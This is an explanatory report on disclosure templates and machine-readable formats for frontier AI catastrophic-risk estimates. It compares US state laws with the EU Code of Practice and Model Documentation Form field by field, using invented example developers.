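# Structured and machine-readable templates for reporting AI risk estimates

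## What a disclosure template does, and why AI risk figures are hard to compare

A disclosure template is a fixed list of items that every reporting firm fills in, with instructions for each item. Financial regulators use templates to collect company accounts, and drug regulators use them to collect safety data. Developers of the most capable AI models ("frontier" models) now have to report to regulators in California and the European Union on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone prepare a biological attack. They report mostly in prose, and each uses its own scale, which makes it hard for a regulator to compare figures between developers or from year to year.

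The regulator wants to compare risk estimates. A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a defined harm is, in numbers or on a rating scale, with the conditions under which it holds. Older industries treat risk as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood, and their figures come with units. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Without "per flight-hour", the first figure would be meaningless. AI developers mostly work instead with capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards. A developer can report that a model stayed below its threshold without giving a probability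 for any harm.

### From a sentence to a record

Suppose an invented company writes this in a safety report about its invented model, Alder 3:

> We estimate a 0.4% chance that, within twelve months of release and with our current safeguards in place, somebody will use Alder 3 to carry out a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. This is the median estimate of twelve outside experts.

In narrative reporting, a company gives its risk estimate in a sentence, and a person has to find it, read it and decide whether the next company's sentence is about the same thing. A paper form makes the estimate easier to find because every company fills in the same boxes in the same order. It helps less with interpreting the answers, since the box for probability may hold "0.4%", "less than half a percent" or "see section 6". Digital forms can have the same limitation. For example, the European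 Commission offers its Model Documentation Form, in which developers record basic facts about a general-purpose model, as a Word file.

Machine-readable data store each value together with its meaning, so software can extract both without interpreting prose. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for machine-readable AI risk records that programs could parse, check and compare. They complain that most of today's AI "nutrition labels" have neither a standard structure nor explicit version numbers.

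Turning the Alder sentence into data starts with breaking it into fields. A field is one slot in the template, with a name, a definition, a permitted type of value and a rule on whether the company must fill it in.

| Field | Permitted value | Entry for Alder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | one term from a closed list | biological attack |
| Outcome threshold | whole number; an event counts if it kills more people than this | 50 |
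| Horizon | months from release | 12 |
| Model snapshot | identifier of one frozen version | alder-3-2026-09-14 |
| Safeguards | "none" or "as deployed" | as deployed |
| Method | one term from a closed list | expert judgement |
| Probability | number from 0 to 1 | 0.004 |

The exercise has already revealed a gap in the sentence, which named a product but not the exact model version. A company may serve several versions of a model under one product name. The snapshot field needs the exact version, so somebody at the company had to look it up.

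The closed lists for harm and method are controlled vocabularies, which are sets of permitted terms, each with a definition. Without one, the first company types "bioterrorism", the second types "CBRN misuse" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and a program cannot determine how far the two overlap. The definitions are in a taxonomy, the published dictionary of every concept that a filing may report. A company would use it to check whether an attack with a toxin counts as biological, or whether deaths in the panic afterwards count towards the 50.

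The schema is a description of the template that software can read. It lists the seven fields, the type of value each takes and which are compulsory. Validation rules are the automatic tests that go with it. They would reject a blank horizon or a probability of 4, but they would not catch a clerk who typed 0.4 for 0.4%, because 0.4 is a valid probability, even though it is a hundred times too high. Once the record passes, the company submits it. A filing is the completed template from one firm on one date. If the experts later revise their estimate, the new figure goes into a new filing.

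### Two sentences that nobody can rank

Suppose that, of two more invented developers, one writes that "the risk is very low" and the other writes "under 1%". Neither statement gives a regulator grounds to rank the two developers, although the second looks more rigorous.

"Very low" has no standard numerical meaning. The closest phrase with an official definition, "very unlikely", has at least two: 5–20% in the guidelines of the US intelligence community, and under 10% in those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. The overlap averaged 32% with the words alone and 66% when the official range followed the phrase in brackets.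 A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up note, made no substantial difference. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened such a linked table about one time in eight, so most readers would probably miss a definition in an appendix. People also read the same phrase differently depending on how bad the consequence is, which is a problem when reporting catastrophic risks.

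"Under 1%" avoids the ambiguity of words and not much else. It is a ceiling, equally true of 0.9% and of one in a million. Before ranking it against anything, a regulator would have to know:

- Which harm the figure covers. A biological attack, a cyberattack on a power grid and a model escaping its developer's control are different events, and the company may have considered only one.
- What size of harm counts. For the same model, the chance of an event that kills more than 50 people is at least as high as the chance of one that kills more than a million, and probably much higher.
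- Over what period. A constant risk of 1% a year, with each year independent of the last, comes to about 9.6% over ten years.
- For which model. The figure might concern one exact version, a product line or everything the company runs.
- With which safeguards. Risk managers separate inherent risk, before any protective measures, from residual risk, which remains after them. Some AI developers report marginal risk instead, the difference from a chosen baseline, and the baselines vary: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model, a competitor's model.
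- By what method the company arrived at it. A calculation through each step of an attack deserves a different reading from a show of hands.

If every company uses the latest model on the market as its baseline, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also raises this danger.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stated its risk question properly. It asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm was to result from a named AI risk between 2025 and 2030 if governments and organisations continued their existing practices. Each expert spread 100 points across the five levels. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, for example more than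 a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A developer's estimate of "under 1%" need not contradict this, because the experts were judging AI worldwide over five years and the developer may have been judging one model.

There is a reasonable case against asking for numbers at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that they can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk, and that some dangers, such as loss of control over AI, have no relevant historical record to calculate from. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accordingly accepts a rating such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood against impact, or a percentage range. This flexibility may be honest, but a regulator who receives one of each cannot compare them directly. The objection also applies much more to requiring a single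 number than to using template fields, since a field can hold a range or a defined rating. A rating of "moderate" leaves open the same six questions as "under 1%" does.

### What a template can deliver

Advocates of templates tend to promise comparability, which is one of three things a template might deliver. A template can deliver some of these without the others. Findability means that a regulator can locate what each developer said about biological attack without reading every report in full. Consistency of format means that all the answers appear in the same place, in the same units and as the same type of value. Comparability of content means that when two figures differ, it is because the risks differ and not because the two companies measured different things.

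Risk estimates can be easy to find and uniformly formatted but still not comparable. Suppose a rival of the Alder company files the same seven fields with a probability of 0.008. Both filings pass every validation rule, and both give "expert judgement" as the method. But Alder used outside experts, who counted only attacks that could not have happened without the model, while the rival polled its own staff and had them count any attack in which the model played a part. Software will put the two figures in the same column, and readers will conclude that the second model is twice as dangerous. A careful reader of the original prose might have noticed the difference.

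*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) looks at system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe an AI system and its safety testing. It finds that companies use different sections, metrics and categories of risk, which makes comparison between vendors "exceedingly difficult". Common headings would easily standardize the sections, but standardizing the metrics and categories requires agreement on definitions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for standard templates that allow comparison across the industry, but adds that their value depends on whether regulators have the capacity to assess what they receive.

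### What free narrative yields

Company annual reports offer a large test of how well prose discloses risk, because British law requires companies to describe their principal risks and largely leaves the wording to them. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, processed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. A keyword filter picked out 24,189 passages about AI. A language model then labelled each passage by type (a use of AI, a risk from it, a supplier, a past harm) and rated how much substance it had. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" gets the middle rating because it names an area of risk but gives no detail. A passage gets the top rating only if it describes a specific mechanism and includes concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

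In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% five years earlier. Only 4.3% contained disclosure that Jaworski and Sutton class as substantive. Pure boilerplate was fairly rare; 78.5% of the reports that mentioned an AI risk fell in the middle band, which named a concern but gave no mechanism or remedy. Since 2023 the number of reports that mention AI risk has risen sharply, but the share of them with substantive disclosure has stayed at about one in ten. A manual check found actual incidents of harm in four of the 9,821 reports.

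The 4.3% figure is probably somewhat low, because each report takes the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed passage among several vague ones does not count as substantive. A language model assigned the labels. When tested against 474 passages annotated by only one person, it found 97% of the true risk passages, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were actually risks. Jaworski and Sutton treat the substance rating as approximate. Their sample covers listed companies in general, many of them investment funds, so it is better evidence about free-narrative reporting than about AI developers.

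Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for vague disclosures without choosing among them: annual reports favour hedged language, boards lack the expertise to be specific, companies want to signal awareness to regulators, and detail may create legal liability. A template would help with only some of these. A compulsory field can press a company to disclose a figure it would rather withhold, but a company that never made an estimate would have nothing truthful to enter.

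Narrative disclosures are also hard to compare when documents other than annual reports are included. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, drawing on 13,999 search results, and found that the documents varied in type, format and vocabulary. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk anywhere, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, with additions for their sector and role. They point to climate reporting, which was similarly disordered at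 first, then gained a common framework and later legal requirements.

An existing form with no item for AI does not help much either. US companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between annual reports. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) examined 7,856 such filings that concerned AI and found that they were almost entirely about commercial matters. Companies reported most AI-related impacts under a voluntary catch-all heading, apparently because they were unsure where else to put them. The Council proposes a dedicated item for AI incidents and machine-readable tags for the main AI disclosures.

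### The 2024 proposal for frontier developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early and fairly complete design for reporting by developers of frontier models. The reporting was meant to raise awareness of new risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information about the technology to regulate it. Most of the design concerns who receives what. Only government would receive details of training runs, computing power and planned applications. Government, independent experts and other developers would all receive information on risk assessments, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, though other developers would receive it only if they contributed reports of their own.

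Kolt and colleagues sketched a voluntary reporting scheme and a legal one. Under the voluntary scheme, developers might pay a bond up front and get it back in stages as they reported in good faith, and competitors would see anonymised versions of damaging information. The legal scheme would protect companies from liability arising from what they disclosed and penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also noted that a duty to hand over test results may discourage a company from testing thoroughly, a perverse incentive that any template would share.

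The proposal gives much less detail about what a report would contain. Its appendices on cybersecurity and biosecurity list topics for developers to describe, such as the results of penetration tests or evidence that a model can help someone synthesise a controlled pathogen. No item calls for the probability of a harm, a time period or a threshold. Kolt and colleagues noticed the same lack of detail in President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked. It required developers to give the government "information, reports, or records" about their most powerful models, without specifying the contents or format of those reports.

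## What developers must report now, and in what form

Later laws specify much of the report content that President Biden's order left open. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the EU has a Code of Practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. All four list what a developer must report. Only Illinois has a rule, one sentence long, on the format of a risk assessment.

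### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois came third when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026) reports, and the law also takes effect in January 2027.

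The later two laws copy much of the first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the three laws as a de facto national standard. Each law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. The duties to report on risk apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

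All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information the public could easily have found elsewhere does not count.

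This definition would help a regulator somewhat in interpreting "under 1%", because it sets the size of harm and narrows the kinds of harm. It doesn't specify a time period, an estimation method or which safeguards to assume. It also doesn't attach a number to "material", so a developer has to decide whether a one-in-10,000 chance qualifies. The invented Alder company would also have to redo its estimate, because it counted only attacks that kill more than 50 people and the statutes count serious injuries too.

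Developers report in a public document called a transparency report, which they must publish on their website when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer has to include seven items:

- its website address
- a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

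A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The first seven items would fit easily in a spreadsheet, but none of them measures risk. The items on risk are all summaries, which can be any length and use any scale.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Its transparency report then summarises the assessments carried out under that framework. The framework also describes how the developer decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore chooses its own thresholds and methods, assesses its own models, and decides when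 a new report is needed.

The California Legislature seems to have intended something stricter. SB 53's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members about to vote, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer can comply by putting everything in a system card. New York's lawmakers repeated the finding about standardised disclosure almost word for word and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, adopted the same transparency report requirement as California.

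#### Risk from models that nobody outside has seen

Large developers must also report on models they use internally, including unreleased ones. In California, they send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. In New York, the summary goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule. Illinois developers will report to the state's emergency management agency on a schedule the developer specifies. It is unclear whether the agency must agree to that schedule, because a closing phrase about its agreement could apply to the schedule or only to later updates.

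The statute refers to "any assessment" but sets no minimum number, so a company that assessed nothing during a quarter would apparently have nothing to send. It could not easily avoid assessments altogether, because it would still have to explain in its framework how it assesses and manages risk from internal use.

In California, developers file reports through an online portal. Cal OES's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, says the portal accepts safety incident reports and internal-use summaries, and repeats SB 53's wording on the summaries. For incidents, the statute provides a small template by requiring the reporting mechanism to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It has no equivalent list for the risk summaries, although they are probably harder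 to write consistently.

### "Machine-readable" in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the exception. It requires large developers to provide the same risk summaries as California does, but "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". Davis Wright Tremaine's list of what makes Illinois different covers audits, whistleblowers and local regulation, but omits this requirement.

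The effect of the requirement depends on what "machine-readable" means, which the Act does not define. A strict reading would require the summaries to have a schema and a taxonomy, while a loose one would accept a PDF with selectable text, so developers who publish system cards would already comply. The section containing the requirement names no schema, vocabulary or file type. If each developer invented its own data format, the summaries would be machine-readable in the strict sense but could not be compared directly.

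The requirement applies to the public summaries but not to the quarterly ones on internal use. Its stated purpose is verification rather than comparison, and a program could check a company's claim against that company's own test results even if no other company used the same fields. Another provision lets developers publish the summaries inside a larger document, such as a system card. Doing so complies with the paragraph that lists the summaries, but it is unclear whether it also satisfies the separate paragraph on format.

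The start date is also uncertain. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no later date for transparency reports. However, large developers do not need a framework until 1 January 2028, and the summaries cover assessments made under that framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the timetable is consistent with either year. Independent auditors will start checking compliance in 2028, and unless the state issues guidance first, an auditor may decide what "machine-readable" means.

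State officials have some power to impose forms. In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office" that administers the law. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill gives the Illinois agency the same power over a similar statement. So both states planned a standard form for ownership information but let companies write their risk assessments in their own way.

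New York has the clearest route to a risk template without new legislation. The New York State Senate's text authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the Act, and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. A rule that set the fields of the risk summaries would plausibly fall within that power. By contrast, SB 53's section on reports to Cal OES mentions regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as an adequate substitute.

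### The EU Code: a compulsory estimate in any format

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks developers to report more than the state laws do. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs commits to assessing "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and to sending the results to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for those models.

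Measure 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. No American state requires this, so a Californian developer can summarise an assessment that covered only whether a model passed a capability test.

The same measure then allows the estimate to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, in any "adequate" format. One of its examples, a single score such as "moderate", merges probability and severity, so the AI Office cannot tell a likely small harm from an unlikely enormous one. Another, a matrix entry such as "unlikely" by "high", keeps the two separate but leaves both undefined. A third, a range of percentages against a range of damage in euros, has units but would need some conversion to express deaths. None of the examples includes a time period.

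Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk estimation, which could push them towards numbers. If leading developers moved to probability distributions, a rating of "moderate" alone would begin to look out of date. But Measure 3.4 explicitly permits qualitative estimates, and a developer could cite it in defence of them unless the measure is changed.

The estimate may also have little effect on the decision to release a model. Measure 4.1 tells developers to judge whether a risk is acceptable mainly by using risk tiers, which they define by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers can also use risk estimates to define a tier, but they don't have to. They must take the estimate into account when they apply the tiers, but a company can base most of its case on a capability test and fill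 in the probability because the Code requires one.

#### What goes into the Model Report

The estimate reaches the AI Office as part of a Safety and Security Model Report, which the Code sets out in five measures:

- Measure 7.1 covers the model: its architecture, training, capabilities and expected uses, and how its versions differ in their risks and safeguards. It also covers the principles the developer wants the model to follow and the standing instructions it runs under.
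- Measure 7.2 covers the decision to proceed. The developer justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, gives its safety margins, names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explains how it decided and whether outsiders had a say.
- Measure 7.3 covers the risk analysis and is by far the longest. It includes the estimates from Measure 3.4, the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the safeguards and their limitations, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.
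- Measure 7.4 covers outside scrutiny: available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no independent evaluator.
- Measure 7.5 covers changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Much of the information needed to compare risk estimates is therefore somewhere in the report. Measure 7.3 requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model "fully elicited", meaning after testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. This is close to the distinction between residual and inherent risk. The AI Office should be able to tell which version of the model the developer means from the information required by Measure 7.1. The time period that the estimate covers is clearly missing.

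Most of the items require "a description", "a justification" or "an explanation". The requirement for five random samples per test is one of the few that an official could check by counting. The Code provides no form for the Model Report, although the EU has fixed forms for basic facts about a model and for serious incidents. Signatories may refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, and may cover several models in one report if the risk work on one makes no sense without the others. Small companies may give less detail. These are reasonable ways to save effort, but each makes it harder to obtain one complete record per model.

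One forecast in the Code has a natural unit. In its safety framework, a signatory estimates when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and gives the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Dates are easy to compare between companies, but the tiers are not because each company defines its own.

| Document | Goes to | When | Rule on format |
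|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, California and New York | the public | at or before release | none; a system card will do |
| Transparency report, Illinois | the public | at or before release | risk summaries "machine-readable", undefined |
| Internal-use summary, all three states | state agency | every three months or another schedule | none in the statutes |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | by the time the model goes on the market | any adequate format for the estimate |

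### Who gets to read it

Under Measure 7.7, developers give the EU's AI Office the full Model Report, with redactions only where a national security law requires them. The office must keep the report confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. Measure 10.2 also requires developers to publish a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the risk results and safeguards. They can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They have to publish only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and not at all for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

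Measure 10.2 does not require the public summary to include the risk estimate. A developer could give the AI Office a probability distribution but tell the public only that the risk is moderate, and researchers comparing published summaries would not know the distribution existed.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must contain the material in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, but the risk estimates fall under Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks, officials could therefore have the company's argument that the risk is acceptable but not its estimate of how large the risk is.

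In the American states, the main report on a released model is public from the start, but the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction clause in California's SB 53 does not require the developer to send that text to the state, so state officials may see only the same redacted report as the public.

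Internal-use summaries are confidential in all three states. In California, Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure was one of several changes lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents. The public will not see the summaries in aggregate either, because the annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers only safety incidents.

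New York has a similar exemption, but it appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the lawmakers intended, though a journalist's lawyer could argue for the literal reading.

New York's law is also the only one of the three that expressly allows the office to share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The equivalent clause in Illinois covers incident reports, and California's covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. Since the largest developers will file in all three states, an agency comparing one company's summary for March with another's for May may want to ask a sister agency how it interpreted the same documents. The laws in Illinois and California do not clearly allow this.

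### When every developer brings its own scale

All four regimes let developers assess risk against their own published frameworks, so comparisons between companies depend on how precise those frameworks are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

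Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. The ceiling was 75% for governance and 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would learn little about how to define and measure risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several companies measured risk relative to their competitors.

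These scores call for some caution because the benchmark adapts practices from industries with decades of accident data, and the scoring involves judgement. The scores reflect companies' written commitments. Companies may do more in practice, and some have probably revised their frameworks since. A framework is also a policy, not a risk report, so a company with a vague policy could still publish a precise estimate, although the policy would not oblige it to do so again for the next model.

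*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group ARI, criticises the state laws for requiring frameworks without guaranteeing that they are adequate. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards, but the plan's thresholds would use model behaviour or test results, and it does not call for a probability of harm. If Congress adopted the plan as written, American developers would have firmer thresholds but still no shared scale for risk.

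Suppose three developers each report to the AI Office on biological risk, and each uses a different one of the example formats in Measure 3.4.

| | Birch | Cedar | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | biological weapons | biological attack with more than 50 deaths |
| Rating scale | "moderate", on Birch's own four-step scale | "unlikely" by "high" | percentage range by range of damage in euros |
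| Numeric probability | none | none | 0.1–1% |
| Horizon | not stated | while the model is on the market | 12 months |
| Safeguards assumed | as deployed | none | as deployed |

The harm categories overlap but don't match. Birch's includes every biological attack and much else, so its rating could come entirely from chemical weapons. Rowan's leaves out attacks that kill 50 people or fewer, which Cedar presumably counts. If all three had given numbers on the same terms, an official could at least say that the risk in a broad category is no smaller than the risk in a narrow one within it. But two gave their ratings in words and only one gave a percentage, so an official can't make even that comparison.

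The ratings cannot be converted into one another. "Moderate" has no meaning outside Birch's scale, and it does not separate likelihood from damage. Cedar's "unlikely" might mean 20% or 2%, while Rowan's range goes no higher than 1%. Cedar may well have the safer model even though its estimate looks higher, because that estimate covers the model's whole time on the market and assumes no safeguards, both of which raise it.

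An official could reconcile the time horizons only by finding out how long Cedar expects to sell the model and making an assumption about whether the risk stays constant over that time. There is nothing to convert for Birch.

The safeguards row is the only one the AI Office can fix using information it already receives. Measure 7.3 requires Cedar to compare its risk with and without safeguards, so the missing half of the comparison should be in its report, probably in prose some pages away. Birch and Rowan both assume the safeguards they have deployed. Their safeguards will differ, but the estimates can still be compared because the regulator wants to know how much risk remains after each company applies its own.

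## The EU forms, field by field

The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* is the EU's standard form for basic facts about a model, with 36 labelled items in eight groups. Because of this form, the AI Office would find it easier to compare the size of Birch's, Cedar's and Rowan's models than their risk estimates.

| Group | What the developer enters | Main type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| General information | company and model names, release dates, proof of authenticity, any models it modified to make this one | names and dates |
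| Model properties | architecture, types of input and output, number of parameters | tick boxes, numbers, short prose |
| Distribution and licences | how customers get the model and on what terms | lists and links |
| Use | intended or prohibited uses, required hardware and software | prose |
| Training process | main steps and design choices | prose |
| Data | sources, quantity, filtering | tick boxes, numbers, prose |
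| Computing resources | training time, number of operations | numbers |
| Energy | energy used in training, computation used in running the model | numbers |

The Form is optional even for companies that sign the Code. Signatories must record everything the Form covers, but they may use their own document. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) presents the Form as a convenient way to collect the information in one place.

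### Who sees which figure

Three columns of crosses on the right of the Form show which groups can receive each item: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI in each member state, and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. Companies give downstream providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request its items, and national authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are strictly necessary. The Office therefore doesn't automatically receive completed forms to compare, and would have to send and justify 20 separate requests to get training compute figures from 20 companies.

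For several quantities the Form has two entries, a precise one for the AI Office and a coarser one for everybody else, presumably to protect commercial secrets.

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | at least two significant figures | one of eight size bands | the same size band |
| Training data | at least two significant figures | at least one significant figure | nothing |
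| Training time | days and hardware-days, at least one significant figure | one of four ranges | nothing |
| Training computation | at least two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Training energy | at least two significant figures | the same figure | nothing |

The entries for training computation show how much detail the coarser version omits. Suppose Birch, Cedar and Rowan count the arithmetic operations they used to train their models. An "order of magnitude" is a power of ten, but the Form has no rule for whether to drop the leading digits or round to the nearest power, so the table gives both readings.

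| | Operations used | AI Office | National authority, digits dropped | National authority, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 1.24 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Cedar | 8.76 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Rowan | 1.13 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

The AI Office can rank all three, and rounding changes its figures by no more than about 5%. If the companies drop digits, a national authority sees Birch and Cedar as equal, although Cedar used about seven times as much computation. It also sees Rowan as ten times larger than Cedar, when the real difference is less than a third. If the companies round instead, Cedar looks equal to Rowan. If each company interprets the instruction its own way, the authority can't tell which of these errors it is making.

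Parameters are the internal numbers that are adjusted during a model's training, and their total is the usual measure of its size. The Form's example for the AI Office is 7.3 × 10^10, or 73 billion. A national authority or a customer would learn only that this model falls in the band from 50 billion to 100 billion. The bands vary considerably in width. This one covers a doubling, the next runs from 100 billion to 500 billion, and the last has no upper limit, so models with 1.1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters fall in the same band. The bands also overlap at their edges, so a model with exactly 5 billion parameters fits two of them.

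The Form has the developer fill in both a precise figure and the band it falls in, and the two can disagree. Software can derive the band from the figure, but not the reverse, so a template could collect only the figure. If both fields are kept, a validation rule would catch a 73-billion-parameter model ticked as "15B–50B", whereas in a Word file a person has to notice the error.

### Measured how?

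The entries for training computation, training energy and inference (running the finished model) each have a field called "measurement methodology". The AI Act allows the Commission to set standard measurement methods. Until it does, developers describe their own.

These descriptions matter because the main field accepts either a measurement or an estimate, and companies may count different things. One might include only its final training run, while another adds the computation used to produce synthetic data (data generated by AI models). They would report different totals for identical models. An official could discover this from the methodology field, but would need more information to correct for it. The rules on precision don't help, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still have two significant figures.

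For inference, developers choose both the task they measure and the method. The Form's example task is generating 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. A company that measured a shorter task would report a smaller number, and an official would have to convert it before comparing it with other companies' figures.

According to a footnote, this item is in units of computation, although the heading above it concerns energy, because the energy used in inference depends on more than the model. Developers therefore report only the part that the model determines. The designer of a risk template would face a similar choice. A model's score on a biology test is easier to standardise than the probability of an attack, because the score depends mostly on the model, while the probability also depends on safeguards, users and the outside world.

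### What converts into data and what does not

Much of the Form could be made machine-readable with little disagreement. Signatories report energy use in megawatt-hours and enter release dates with a date picker. The header gives a document version number and the date of the last update, and signatories keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a company made its model by modifying another, it names the original model and its version, so an official could see when two products are based on the same model.

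Other numeric fields are only partly standardised. Developers choose the unit for their training data, which might be tokens, documents or hours of video, so 30 trillion tokens cannot be directly compared with 4 billion documents. Training time in "hardware-days" depends on the chip, so a day on an older Nvidia A100 is not equivalent to a day on an H100.

Fifteen fields require prose of a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on its training, for a total of about 3,000 words. The recommended lengths keep answers short, but two 200-word answers can still contain different kinds of information. Under "intended uses", a company may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits, so one company could list translation and programming as intended uses while another lists only surveillance as a prohibited use.

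The entry "N/A" causes a different problem because it has several meanings. Under dependencies, it means the company didn't build on anyone else's model. Under maximum input size, it means no limit is defined. Under training energy, it means the company couldn't estimate the figure because a hardware or computing supplier hadn't given it critical information. Software would need the rule for each field to distinguish "none" from "unknown". In a risk template, the same entry could mean either that a model poses no biological risk or that nobody assessed that risk.

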